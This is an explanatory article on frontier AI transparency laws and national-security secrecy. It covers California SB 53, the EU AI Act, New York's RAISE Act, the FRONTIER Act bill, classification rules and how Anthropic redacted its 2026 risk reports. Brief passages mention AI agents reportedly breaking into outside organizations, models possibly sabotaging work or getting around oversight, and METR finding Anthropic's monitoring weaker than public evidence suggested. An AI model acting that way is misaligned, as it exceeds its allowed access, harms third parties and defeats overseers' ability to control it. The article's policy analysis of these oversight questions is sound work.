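# AI Transparency Laws and National Security Secrecy

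## What frontier AI disclosure and secrecy rules are about

Frontier AI disclosure rules are laws and government programs through which the companies that build the most capable AI models disclose what those models can do and how the companies manage the dangers. Secrecy rules limit who can receive that information. Legislators worried about accidents and misuse wrote most of the disclosure rules, while the secrecy rules come from commercial law and the long practice of protecting military and intelligence information. Both now apply to the same facts. For example, the public may want to see a safety finding that measures how well a model can break into computer networks, but a foreign intelligence service would also want it.

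### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines the term more precisely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the statute, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need nearly four months.

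Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training a model. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. But compute measures what went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Under President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), federal agencies instead test a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it crosses a threshold set through a classified process. A developer therefore has to ask where it stands under the federal order, whereas California's threshold is public.

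Training an AI model produces its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has judged the leading American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could then quickly adapt them to its own purposes. CSET expects that developing even the option to secure some weights against a state could take years, because companies have to protect models while large numbers of untrusted users are using them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, but it does not require anyone to publish the weights themselves.

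Governments ask AI companies for this information mostly because they cannot observe it themselves. The US government funded or helped develop many earlier strategic technologies, so officials knew a good deal about them from the start. Private companies built frontier AI, and CSET points out that much of the knowledge of what the models can do has stayed inside those companies. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they were concerned about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and that companies' existing voluntary reports were too inconsistent to rely on. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, describes the law as an attempt to turn those voluntary commitments into accountability that somebody can monitor and enforce.

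### A short chronology

The rules are recent, and federal policy has already changed direction once. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the basis for federal reporting of large training runs, on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). California became the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency when it enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Executive Order 14409 followed on June 2, 2026. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

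### Three places a test result can go

Frontier AI disclosure and secrecy rules are about who gets to know what a developer learns about its models. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on twenty practice networks and finds that it can break into fourteen of them without human help.

California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results no later than the release of a model. A test of whether the model can hack without human help belongs in that summary, because the statute counts cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk if the damage is large enough. Anyone can read the summary on the company's website, including journalists, academic security researchers, competitors and foreign intelligence services. It may not give an exact score such as "fourteen out of twenty",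 though. The law calls for a summary and permits redactions, including for national security, so a company might argue that a sentence about "substantial autonomous capability" is enough.

If the company keeps the model in-house for its own engineers, there is no public report. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A few emergency officials learn of the fourteen break-ins, and they can refuse a reporter's request for the summary because the legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law. This is confidential reporting, in which an authority learns the fact and has to keep it from the public, but nobody has formally classified anything.

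The third audience is cleared officials. If the NSA runs the same twenty networks as part of the classified testing under Executive Order 14409 and the model again breaks into fourteen, the score can become classified information. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still sets the general rules for classification, people can read the score only if an agency has found them eligible for access, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information. A voter or a regulator in Sacramento would normally fail the first condition, and so might most of the engineers who built the model. The 2026 order tells agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the company has no guarantee of learning how its own model scored.

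The same fact can be in more than one of these places at once. For example, a company may publish a summary of its own test while the government keeps secret a similar result from its own test.

### Trade secrets, confidential treatment and classification

People arguing about AI secrecy often run together three legal protections that work quite differently.

A company can create a trade secret without any official's approval. Under the U.S. Code (2021), business or technical information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it. The owner can give up the protection at any time by publishing the information, and loses it if the information becomes generally known. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) lists maximum prison terms of ten years for ordinary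 theft of a trade secret and fifteen years when the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The owner can also sue, in some cases for double damages. A new training method fits the definition easily, but an alarming safety score fits it less well because hiding the score may mainly spare the company embarrassment.

Confidential treatment is a duty on the officials who receive a company's information. A legislature usually creates this duty, as in California, and can repeal it. The company normally remains free to publish what it submitted, but it cannot stop officials from disclosing it if the law authorizes them to. Under section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets or operations without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses the job. That section does not cover the state emergency officials in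 California who would read about the fourteen break-ins.

Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power can classify information. They may classify only information that the federal government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, and only if they can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A company's private test of its own AI model does not meet the first condition merely because an official finds the result alarming.

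The official who classified information can declassify it, as can that official's successor, a supervisor or someone with delegated authority. Members of the public can request a review and eventually appeal to an interagency panel. The panel's decisions bind the whole government and only the President can overturn them, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from the oversight office at the National Archives. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, so an appeal is unlikely to bring a prompt answer about a recently released model.

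Leaking classified information carries heavier penalties than the other two, but the law doesn't cover every leak. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) notes that there is no blanket prohibition on disclosure. A federal employee who knowingly removes classified material to keep it somewhere unauthorized risks up to five years in prison. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years for unlawfully passing on national defense information. Giving secrets to someone the leaker has reason to believe is a foreign agent can bring life imprisonment or, in certain circumstances, death. Agencies can also withdraw a security clearance without a trial, which often ends a career.

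A confidential filing under SB 53 has nothing to do with "Confidential" as the official name for the lowest of the three levels of classified information, below Secret and Top Secret.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets any person request federal agency records, including those obtained from companies, and courts can order agencies to release them. Agencies may withhold properly classified information, confidential commercial information and certain other material, and the Act does not cover Congress, the federal courts or state governments (Congressional Research Service, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, 2023).

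### The case for each side

Outsiders can't hold a developer to account for what they can't see. If the company in the example had promised in its published safety framework to hold back any model that broke into more than half of the practice networks, a score of fourteen out of twenty would rule out release. If the score is public and the company releases the model anyway, any security researcher can point out the broken promise. If only the Office of Emergency Services has the score, catching the breach depends on whether a few officials have the time and expertise to notice it. If nobody outside the company has the score, the company can break its promise without facing consequences. CSET wants companies to publish enough supporting evidence for outside experts to form their own opinions. It also says the public should know who has access to capabilities such as hacking, because they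 could help individuals consolidate power.

The case for secrecy starts from the fact that rival states also read public documents. A foreign intelligence service can use a published score to learn which company has the model most worth stealing and roughly what its own country's developers have to match. Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, nevertheless argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that transparency cannot protect the laboratories working toward the most advanced systems from Chinese espionage. He compares these laboratories to private nuclear facilities. He would leave low-risk models almost alone. For intermediate-risk models, he would require transparency but have the state enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. He would treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building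 them, as state secrets.

This is a good argument for better security but a weaker one against disclosure laws. California's legislators did not pass SB 53 mainly to stop espionage, and the law does not require companies to publish the weights, algorithms, and architectures that Arnold most wants to protect. CSET, which otherwise leans toward openness, offers a more direct argument for keeping test results secret. It says the government may want "strategic ambiguity" about frontier capabilities, at least for a while, so that policymakers have time to prepare a response. But it also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information and warns that too much government secrecy could breed mistrust between countries.

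Much of the disagreement is about added intelligence value, meaning what an adversary learns from a disclosure that it couldn't learn from its other sources. Once a model is on sale, a foreign intelligence service can buy access and run its own tests, so published test scores probably add little. For an unreleased model, the scores may be the first good evidence of what the company has achieved. California's distinction between released and in-house models matches this difference fairly closely, whether or not the drafters intended it.

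Defenders of secrecy respond with the mosaic argument, which holds that individually harmless facts become harmful when an adversary combines them. American classification rules already accept a version of this argument. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a further connection that the separate items do not, and that connection would itself qualify for classification. Without this condition, the argument would have no obvious limit, since almost any fact about a frontier model could be part of some mosaic.

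## What the public disclosure laws make companies publish

The disclosure laws give an adversary less to piece together than people arguing about them suggest. European and American legislators made nearly opposite choices about what companies must publish. The EU AI Act makes companies document in some detail how they built a model, but almost all of that stays between the company and the regulator. SB 53 doesn't require companies to describe how they built a model, but it makes large developers publish what they found out about its dangers. Someone who read everything the two laws make public could learn which websites a company scraped and whether it thinks its model could help make a biological weapon, but not how much compute went into training.

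### The EU AI Act

Any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must follow the Act, wherever it has its headquarters. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for these companies. They must keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must inform downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, which is the only document the public has a right to see under these four duties.

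The training summary follows a template. The European Commission explains in its notice on the template that a company can list the main data collections it used, such as large databases or archives, and describe its other sources in a narrative. The Commission links the summary to the interests of copyright holders and other owners of intellectual property, so it is unlikely to contain evidence that a model is dangerous.

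The engineering details go in the technical documentation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, this must include the model's architecture, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), the reasons for the main design choices, the training data, the compute, the training time and the energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, companies must add their evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company whose model broke into fourteen of twenty practice networks would therefore have to record that score in its EU file, but nobody outside government could demand to see it.

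The *Model Documentation Form*, which companies can use to meet Article 53, has boxes beside each item for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, but none for the public. If a company used 3.7 × 10^26 operations to train a model, the AI Office can get that figure to two significant digits. A national regulator can get only the order of magnitude, 10^26, and a downstream provider gets no compute figure at all. The AI Office can also ask for the number of parameters to at least two significant digits, while national authorities and downstream providers get a range, the highest being anything over a trillion. Giving downstream providers only a range is a lenient reading of Annex XII, which lists what they must receive and calls for "the architecture and number of parameters". For the architecture, the form recommends a twenty-word description and offers "a transformer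 architecture" as an example. Competitors would learn very little from this, since nearly all leading language models are transformers.

The form gives national authorities one figure that could reveal detail it otherwise withholds from them. They can get the energy used in training to two significant digits, and an engineer who knew roughly which chips the company used could probably use that to estimate compute more precisely than the order of magnitude given on the line above.

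Even the AI Office gets the form, which includes training compute, only if it asks the company. The Office must state its legal basis and purpose and request only the items it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the Office.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 does not require them to publish any of this, and the authorities must keep what they obtain confidential under Article 78.

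Europeans depend mostly on a voluntary code for public information about a model's dangers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page describes the Code as one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta does not appear on the Commission's list. Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office. It publishes summaries of these only if, and as far as, that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

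This duty is weak because the company makes the first judgment about what is necessary, and it could argue in good faith that the AI Office already has the full report and that a public summary would reduce no risk. If the company does publish a summary of a model report, the summary has to include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. A sentence about "substantial autonomous capability" would probably be enough, as it might be in California.

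The Act's exclusion for national security is narrow. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows Article 2(3) after the amendments of July 2026. The article preserves member states' national security powers and excludes AI systems that people market or use "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to banks and to an army would not meet that condition. The exclusion also covers AI systems, which are finished products, rather than the general-purpose models underneath. So an American developer could hardly withhold its documentation of a commercial model on the ground that the Pentagon also uses it.

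Article 2(8) may matter more for secrecy. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Act doesn't require companies to publish anything at the stage when test results would have the most intelligence value.

### What Brussels has enforced so far

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The separate "transparency requirements" that took effect the same day cover telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and labeling deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing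 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Before then, larger providers had hesitated to share information while some smaller ones had been forthcoming, according to an official cited in March by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The larger providers were also reluctant to publish the training summary, the only document about a model that the Act itself requires them to make public.

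The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. He notes that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many developers had published only sketchy training summaries or none.

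Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not tell Euractiv in August which companies had received requests. By October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, had named two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, and linked the requests to incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside organizations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

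According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too. The answers go to the Commission in confidence, so the public gains directly from this round of enforcement only if it leads companies to publish the missing training summaries. Companies probably worry more that those summaries will invite copyright lawsuits than that they will help foreign spies.

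### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bases a company's duties on two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would have only the smaller set of duties, however capable its model.

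Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

1. drawing on national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
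4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow all of this
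10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

For each subject, the law requires a company to describe its approach. Under the seventh subject, for example, the company does not have to name its suppliers, draw its network or give the address of its servers. But it must comply with whatever it publishes and can be penalized if it doesn't, which gives its lawyers a good reason to keep the wording general. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

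The second public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. These four summaries contain nearly everything in the report that would interest a safety researcher or an intelligence analyst.

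SB 53 does not require developers to publish a model's architecture, number of parameters or exact training compute, or the chips and site used to train it. A company that publishes a report because the law requires it does reveal that the model's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, but the actual figure could be 1.1 × 10^26 or fifty times that. A separate California law on generative AI requires developers to describe their training data on their websites.

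According to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators dropped annual outside audits and requirements to disclose testing from SB 53. Both had been in SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Companies can comply with SB 53 by adding the required items to the system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. The law encourages them to disclose more but does not require it. When a system card gives exact scores on a hacking test, the company has usually chosen to publish them, so repealing SB 53 would not make it stop.

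Two provisions on the federal government have received less attention than the thresholds. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a defense contract with secrecy terms could override the duty to publish. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation also does not count as "deploying" it, so sending a model to government testers does not trigger a public report.

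California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have to publish the basic report. A million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. In Europe, a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

### New York and the federal bill

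The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature first passed was tougher than the final law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it required less public disclosure and had no equivalent of California's transparency report.

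Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to model it more closely on California's law. The amended law drops the ban and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It lowers the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies that already comply with SB 53 should have little more to publish under the amended law. Legislators in Michigan and Illinois have also taken up frontier AI bills.

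Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply similar rules nationally. Its July 2026 text copies much of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and the framework. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill instead defines a large frontier developer as a company that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a heavily funded startup with modest sales that California treats as small, although a laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt. The penalty is again up to $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

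Unlike California's SB 53, the bill would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The developer would then have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. Under SB 53, outsiders can compare a company's promises only with what the company chooses to report. An auditor would see the unredacted records and could interview staff. If the company in the earlier example had released its model despite promising to hold it back, the auditor would have to describe that as a material deviation. Even if the company redacted the score, it would find it hard to justify redacting the auditor's finding that it broke its promise.

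The US House of Representatives text also deals with secret customers more directly than SB 53 does. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, could delay the public transparency report until it first releases the model without those obligations. Meanwhile, it would have to give the report to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. This seems better than California's exception for federal contracts, because someone outside the company and its customer receives the report at once and the public may see it later. But if the developer never releases the model without confidentiality obligations, the public never gets the report.

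Like SB 53, the bill does not require companies to publish compute figures, architecture or training sites. It would require them to register with the Commerce Department and list their offices, but not their data centers.

### Securities filings

Securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety, produced some of the most revealing disclosures of 2026. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts it online. The statement must describe the business and the main risks to it, and investors can sue over material falsehoods and omissions.

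Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October filing that the news site Infobae reported on. In an amended S-1 on November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based that conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

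No AI law requires a company to publish the first of these facts. The second is close to the kind of in-house risk that companies report confidentially to California's emergency officials under SB 53. Yet a foreign government that wants to know how much AI is speeding up American AI research would probably learn more from these two statements than from a typical transparency report. Anyone who wants to restrict the AI laws because of espionage should explain what they would do about the securities laws. The SEC's Rule 171 keeps classified information out of filings but doesn't cover facts the government has never classified.

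However, these laws leave large gaps because they cover only companies that sell securities to the public, and only facts that matter to investors. A model's ability to break into fourteen practice networks might not count as such a fact.

### The laws compared item by item

In the table, "confidential" means an authority receives the information or can demand it, and "public" means the company must publish at least a summary, subject to redaction. The EU column includes the Code of Practice for companies that signed it. New York's amended law would match the California column in nearly every row.

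| Item | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Confidential | Not required | Not required |
| Architecture and parameters | Confidential; outline to downstream providers | Not required | Not required |
| Training data | Public summary; details confidential | Not required (separate state law applies) | Not required |
| Energy used in training | Confidential | Not required | Not required |
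| Location of training site | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Safety framework | Confidential; public summary if necessary | Public (large developers) | Public (large developers) |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Confidential; public summary if necessary | Public summary (large developers) | Public |
| Security practices for weights | Confidential | Public description (large developers) | Public description (large developers) |
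| Independent compliance audit | Not required | Not required | Public, with redactions (large developers) |
| Risk assessments of in-house use | Confidential | Confidential (large developers) | Confidential (large developers) |
| Individual safety incidents | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Model weights | Not required | Not required | Not required |

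## How redaction works and who checks it

Companies can cut parts of the documents that these laws make them publish. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the company decides what to cut. The two laws differ mainly in whether an official ever sees the original.

### California trusts the company

SB 53, officially the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), deals with redaction in one short passage, section 22757.12(f). A company works through it roughly as follows:

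1. It decides what has to come out. It may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.
2. It publishes the rest by the normal deadline.
3. In the published version, it describes what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving away what it is protecting.
4. It keeps the removed information for five years.

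A company doesn't need anyone's approval to redact its report and doesn't have to send anyone the original. For example, if the company whose model broke into fourteen of twenty practice networks put that score in its draft transparency report, it could then black out the number and note that it had removed a test result for national security reasons. Readers would know that there was a score but not what it was. If the company believed that even mentioning a hacking test would help an adversary, it could shorten the note to a few words about "capability information".

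"Necessary" is a fairly demanding standard, and a court could hold a company to it, but getting a case to court is hard. Only the state attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, and only against a large developer, for example for failing to publish "a compliant document". A report full of needless redactions arguably isn't compliant, but the attorney general at first sees only the redacted version, as the public does. SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect the retained original, so the attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or demand it in a lawsuit. A public records request wouldn't help, because the state doesn't have the original.

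An employee is probably the best hope of exposing an unjustified redaction. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who files one. So the engineer who ran the hacking test could tell the attorney general that the stated reason for the redaction was false. The lawyer who prepared the redaction probably wouldn't have this protection, although SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees. Employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from the public records law, so the public might never hear about one that led to no action.

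A company can also withhold information by summarizing it vaguely, which is easier than redacting it. SB 53 asks for summaries of risk assessments, and a company that writes "substantial autonomous capability" in place of a score has provided a summary, so it doesn't have to mark the omission, explain it or keep the score for five years. A transparency report with no redactions may therefore still be incomplete.

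### The federal bill adds a reader

Under section 4(f) of the US House of Representatives bill, a developer that redacts a publication must send the Under Secretary for AI Security an unredacted copy. This is a big improvement on California's approach because the Under Secretary can compare the two versions without waiting for a whistleblower, and can ask the intelligence agencies whether a national security claim makes sense. The Under Secretary may also write rules on what counts as an adequate justification.

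In other respects section 4(f) is looser than SB 53. It doesn't contain the word "necessary", and it lets developers redact to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that California doesn't list. That ground could cover much of what a safety document describes.

Section 4(c) oddly directs the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the annual compliance audit report, and to grant access on request to a version with the same kind of redactions. The Under Secretary would thus get the company's own account in full but the independent auditor's only in redacted form. On a generous reading, section 4(f) fills this gap, because it applies to everything the company publishes under section 4, including the audit report. The company's lawyers would answer that the specific rule for audits overrides the general one. Congress could settle this with one sentence, and it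 should, because an auditor is more likely than the company to write down something embarrassing.

The bill sets stricter rules for the biggest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months must hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted version, and the redactions must be "reasonably necessary". If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redaction and may read the unredacted report in private.

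The bill's procedure for disputing a redaction has no counterpart in SB 53 or elsewhere in the bill. Journalists and researchers can't start it, and it doesn't cover frameworks, transparency reports or the annual audits. The bill also doesn't specify what happens when the Under Secretary rules against the company, although a continuing violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

### Postponing the whole report

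Section 4(d)(3) of the bill lets a developer postpone the transparency report on a model it supplies in confidence for security reasons. The Under Secretary receives the report but doesn't have to approve the delay.

The customer doesn't have to be a government agency. A company that supplied a hacking model to a few banks under nondisclosure agreements could probably qualify for postponement if it wrote the agreements with security in mind. The postponement has no time limit, and the public isn't notified. Readers of a redacted report can see that something is missing, but when a report is postponed, the public may not know the model exists. The Under Secretary could publish a yearly count of postponed reports without identifying any model or customer, but the bill doesn't require it.

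### What Anthropic withheld from the public in 2026

The best evidence of how redaction works comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models and has repeatedly read fuller versions of Anthropic's safety documents. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether two Claude models might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of that report.

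In the public version of the Risk Report it published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It said it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

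Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That seems right, because the public sentence was true but would naturally have led a reader to imagine a more comfortable margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

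Another part of the same Risk Report dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither.

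Anthropic did redact the next report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company had given METR access to data on training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. The assessment estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had been most useful in reaching them. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

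A public reader could not have reached the same conclusion with much confidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue there had been one jump and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument untenable. Readers also can't check the finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

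METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because the public has to trust the reviewers' judgment as well as their honesty. Other experts might have read the same data differently.

### Redaction by contract

SB 53 did not govern Anthropic's cuts to the November assessment. The law covers documents that a frontier developer publishes to comply with it, and an outside evaluator's report isn't one of those. The evaluator's rights come from the terms it negotiated, which varied a good deal within a single year.

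In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Edits of that kind are not marked in the text the way redactions are. Readers know about the arrangement because METR described it on its website.

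Evidence can also stay private without any redaction. Anthropic gave its reviewers a separate document with some of the evidence behind its February 2026 Risk Report, including results from its internal monitoring and details of a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", an error that an ordinary reader probably couldn't have caught. The reviewers accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but they did so because of later evidence and judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

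Evaluators can easily reduce this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals almost nothing to a foreign intelligence service, and it helps readers decide how much to rely on the rest of the report. Legislators could require one from every outside evaluator whose work a developer cites.

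### Does national security serve as cover for embarrassment?

In November, Anthropic gave a competitive reason for its redactions, which is closest to trade secrets among the grounds SB 53 permits. The company could have argued that "other AI developers" include Chinese ones and justified the same cuts on national security grounds, but it didn't. There doesn't seem to be a public tally of the grounds companies cite, and SB 53 doesn't create a register that could be used to compile one. The best-documented redactions are in risk reports and outside reviews, and nearly all come from one company. Nothing in them suggests that companies usually cite national security, but they can't show how often other developers do.

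Critics worry that national security will become the usual excuse for redactions. The company picks the reason, nobody outside has to check it, and most readers don't feel qualified to dispute a claim about national security. Defenders of the law reply that SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that the unredacted original the company retains would reveal any lie.

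This reply works for lies but not very well for omissions. If the company that released its model despite its promise about the practice networks writes that the model stayed within the limit, it has made a false statement about complying with its framework, and the retained score proves it. If it blacks out the score and doesn't mention the limit, it has still broken its promise, but it is hard to point to a false sentence. The label "national security" might be false, but the prohibition covers statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework, and a reason for a redaction doesn't fit neatly under any of these.

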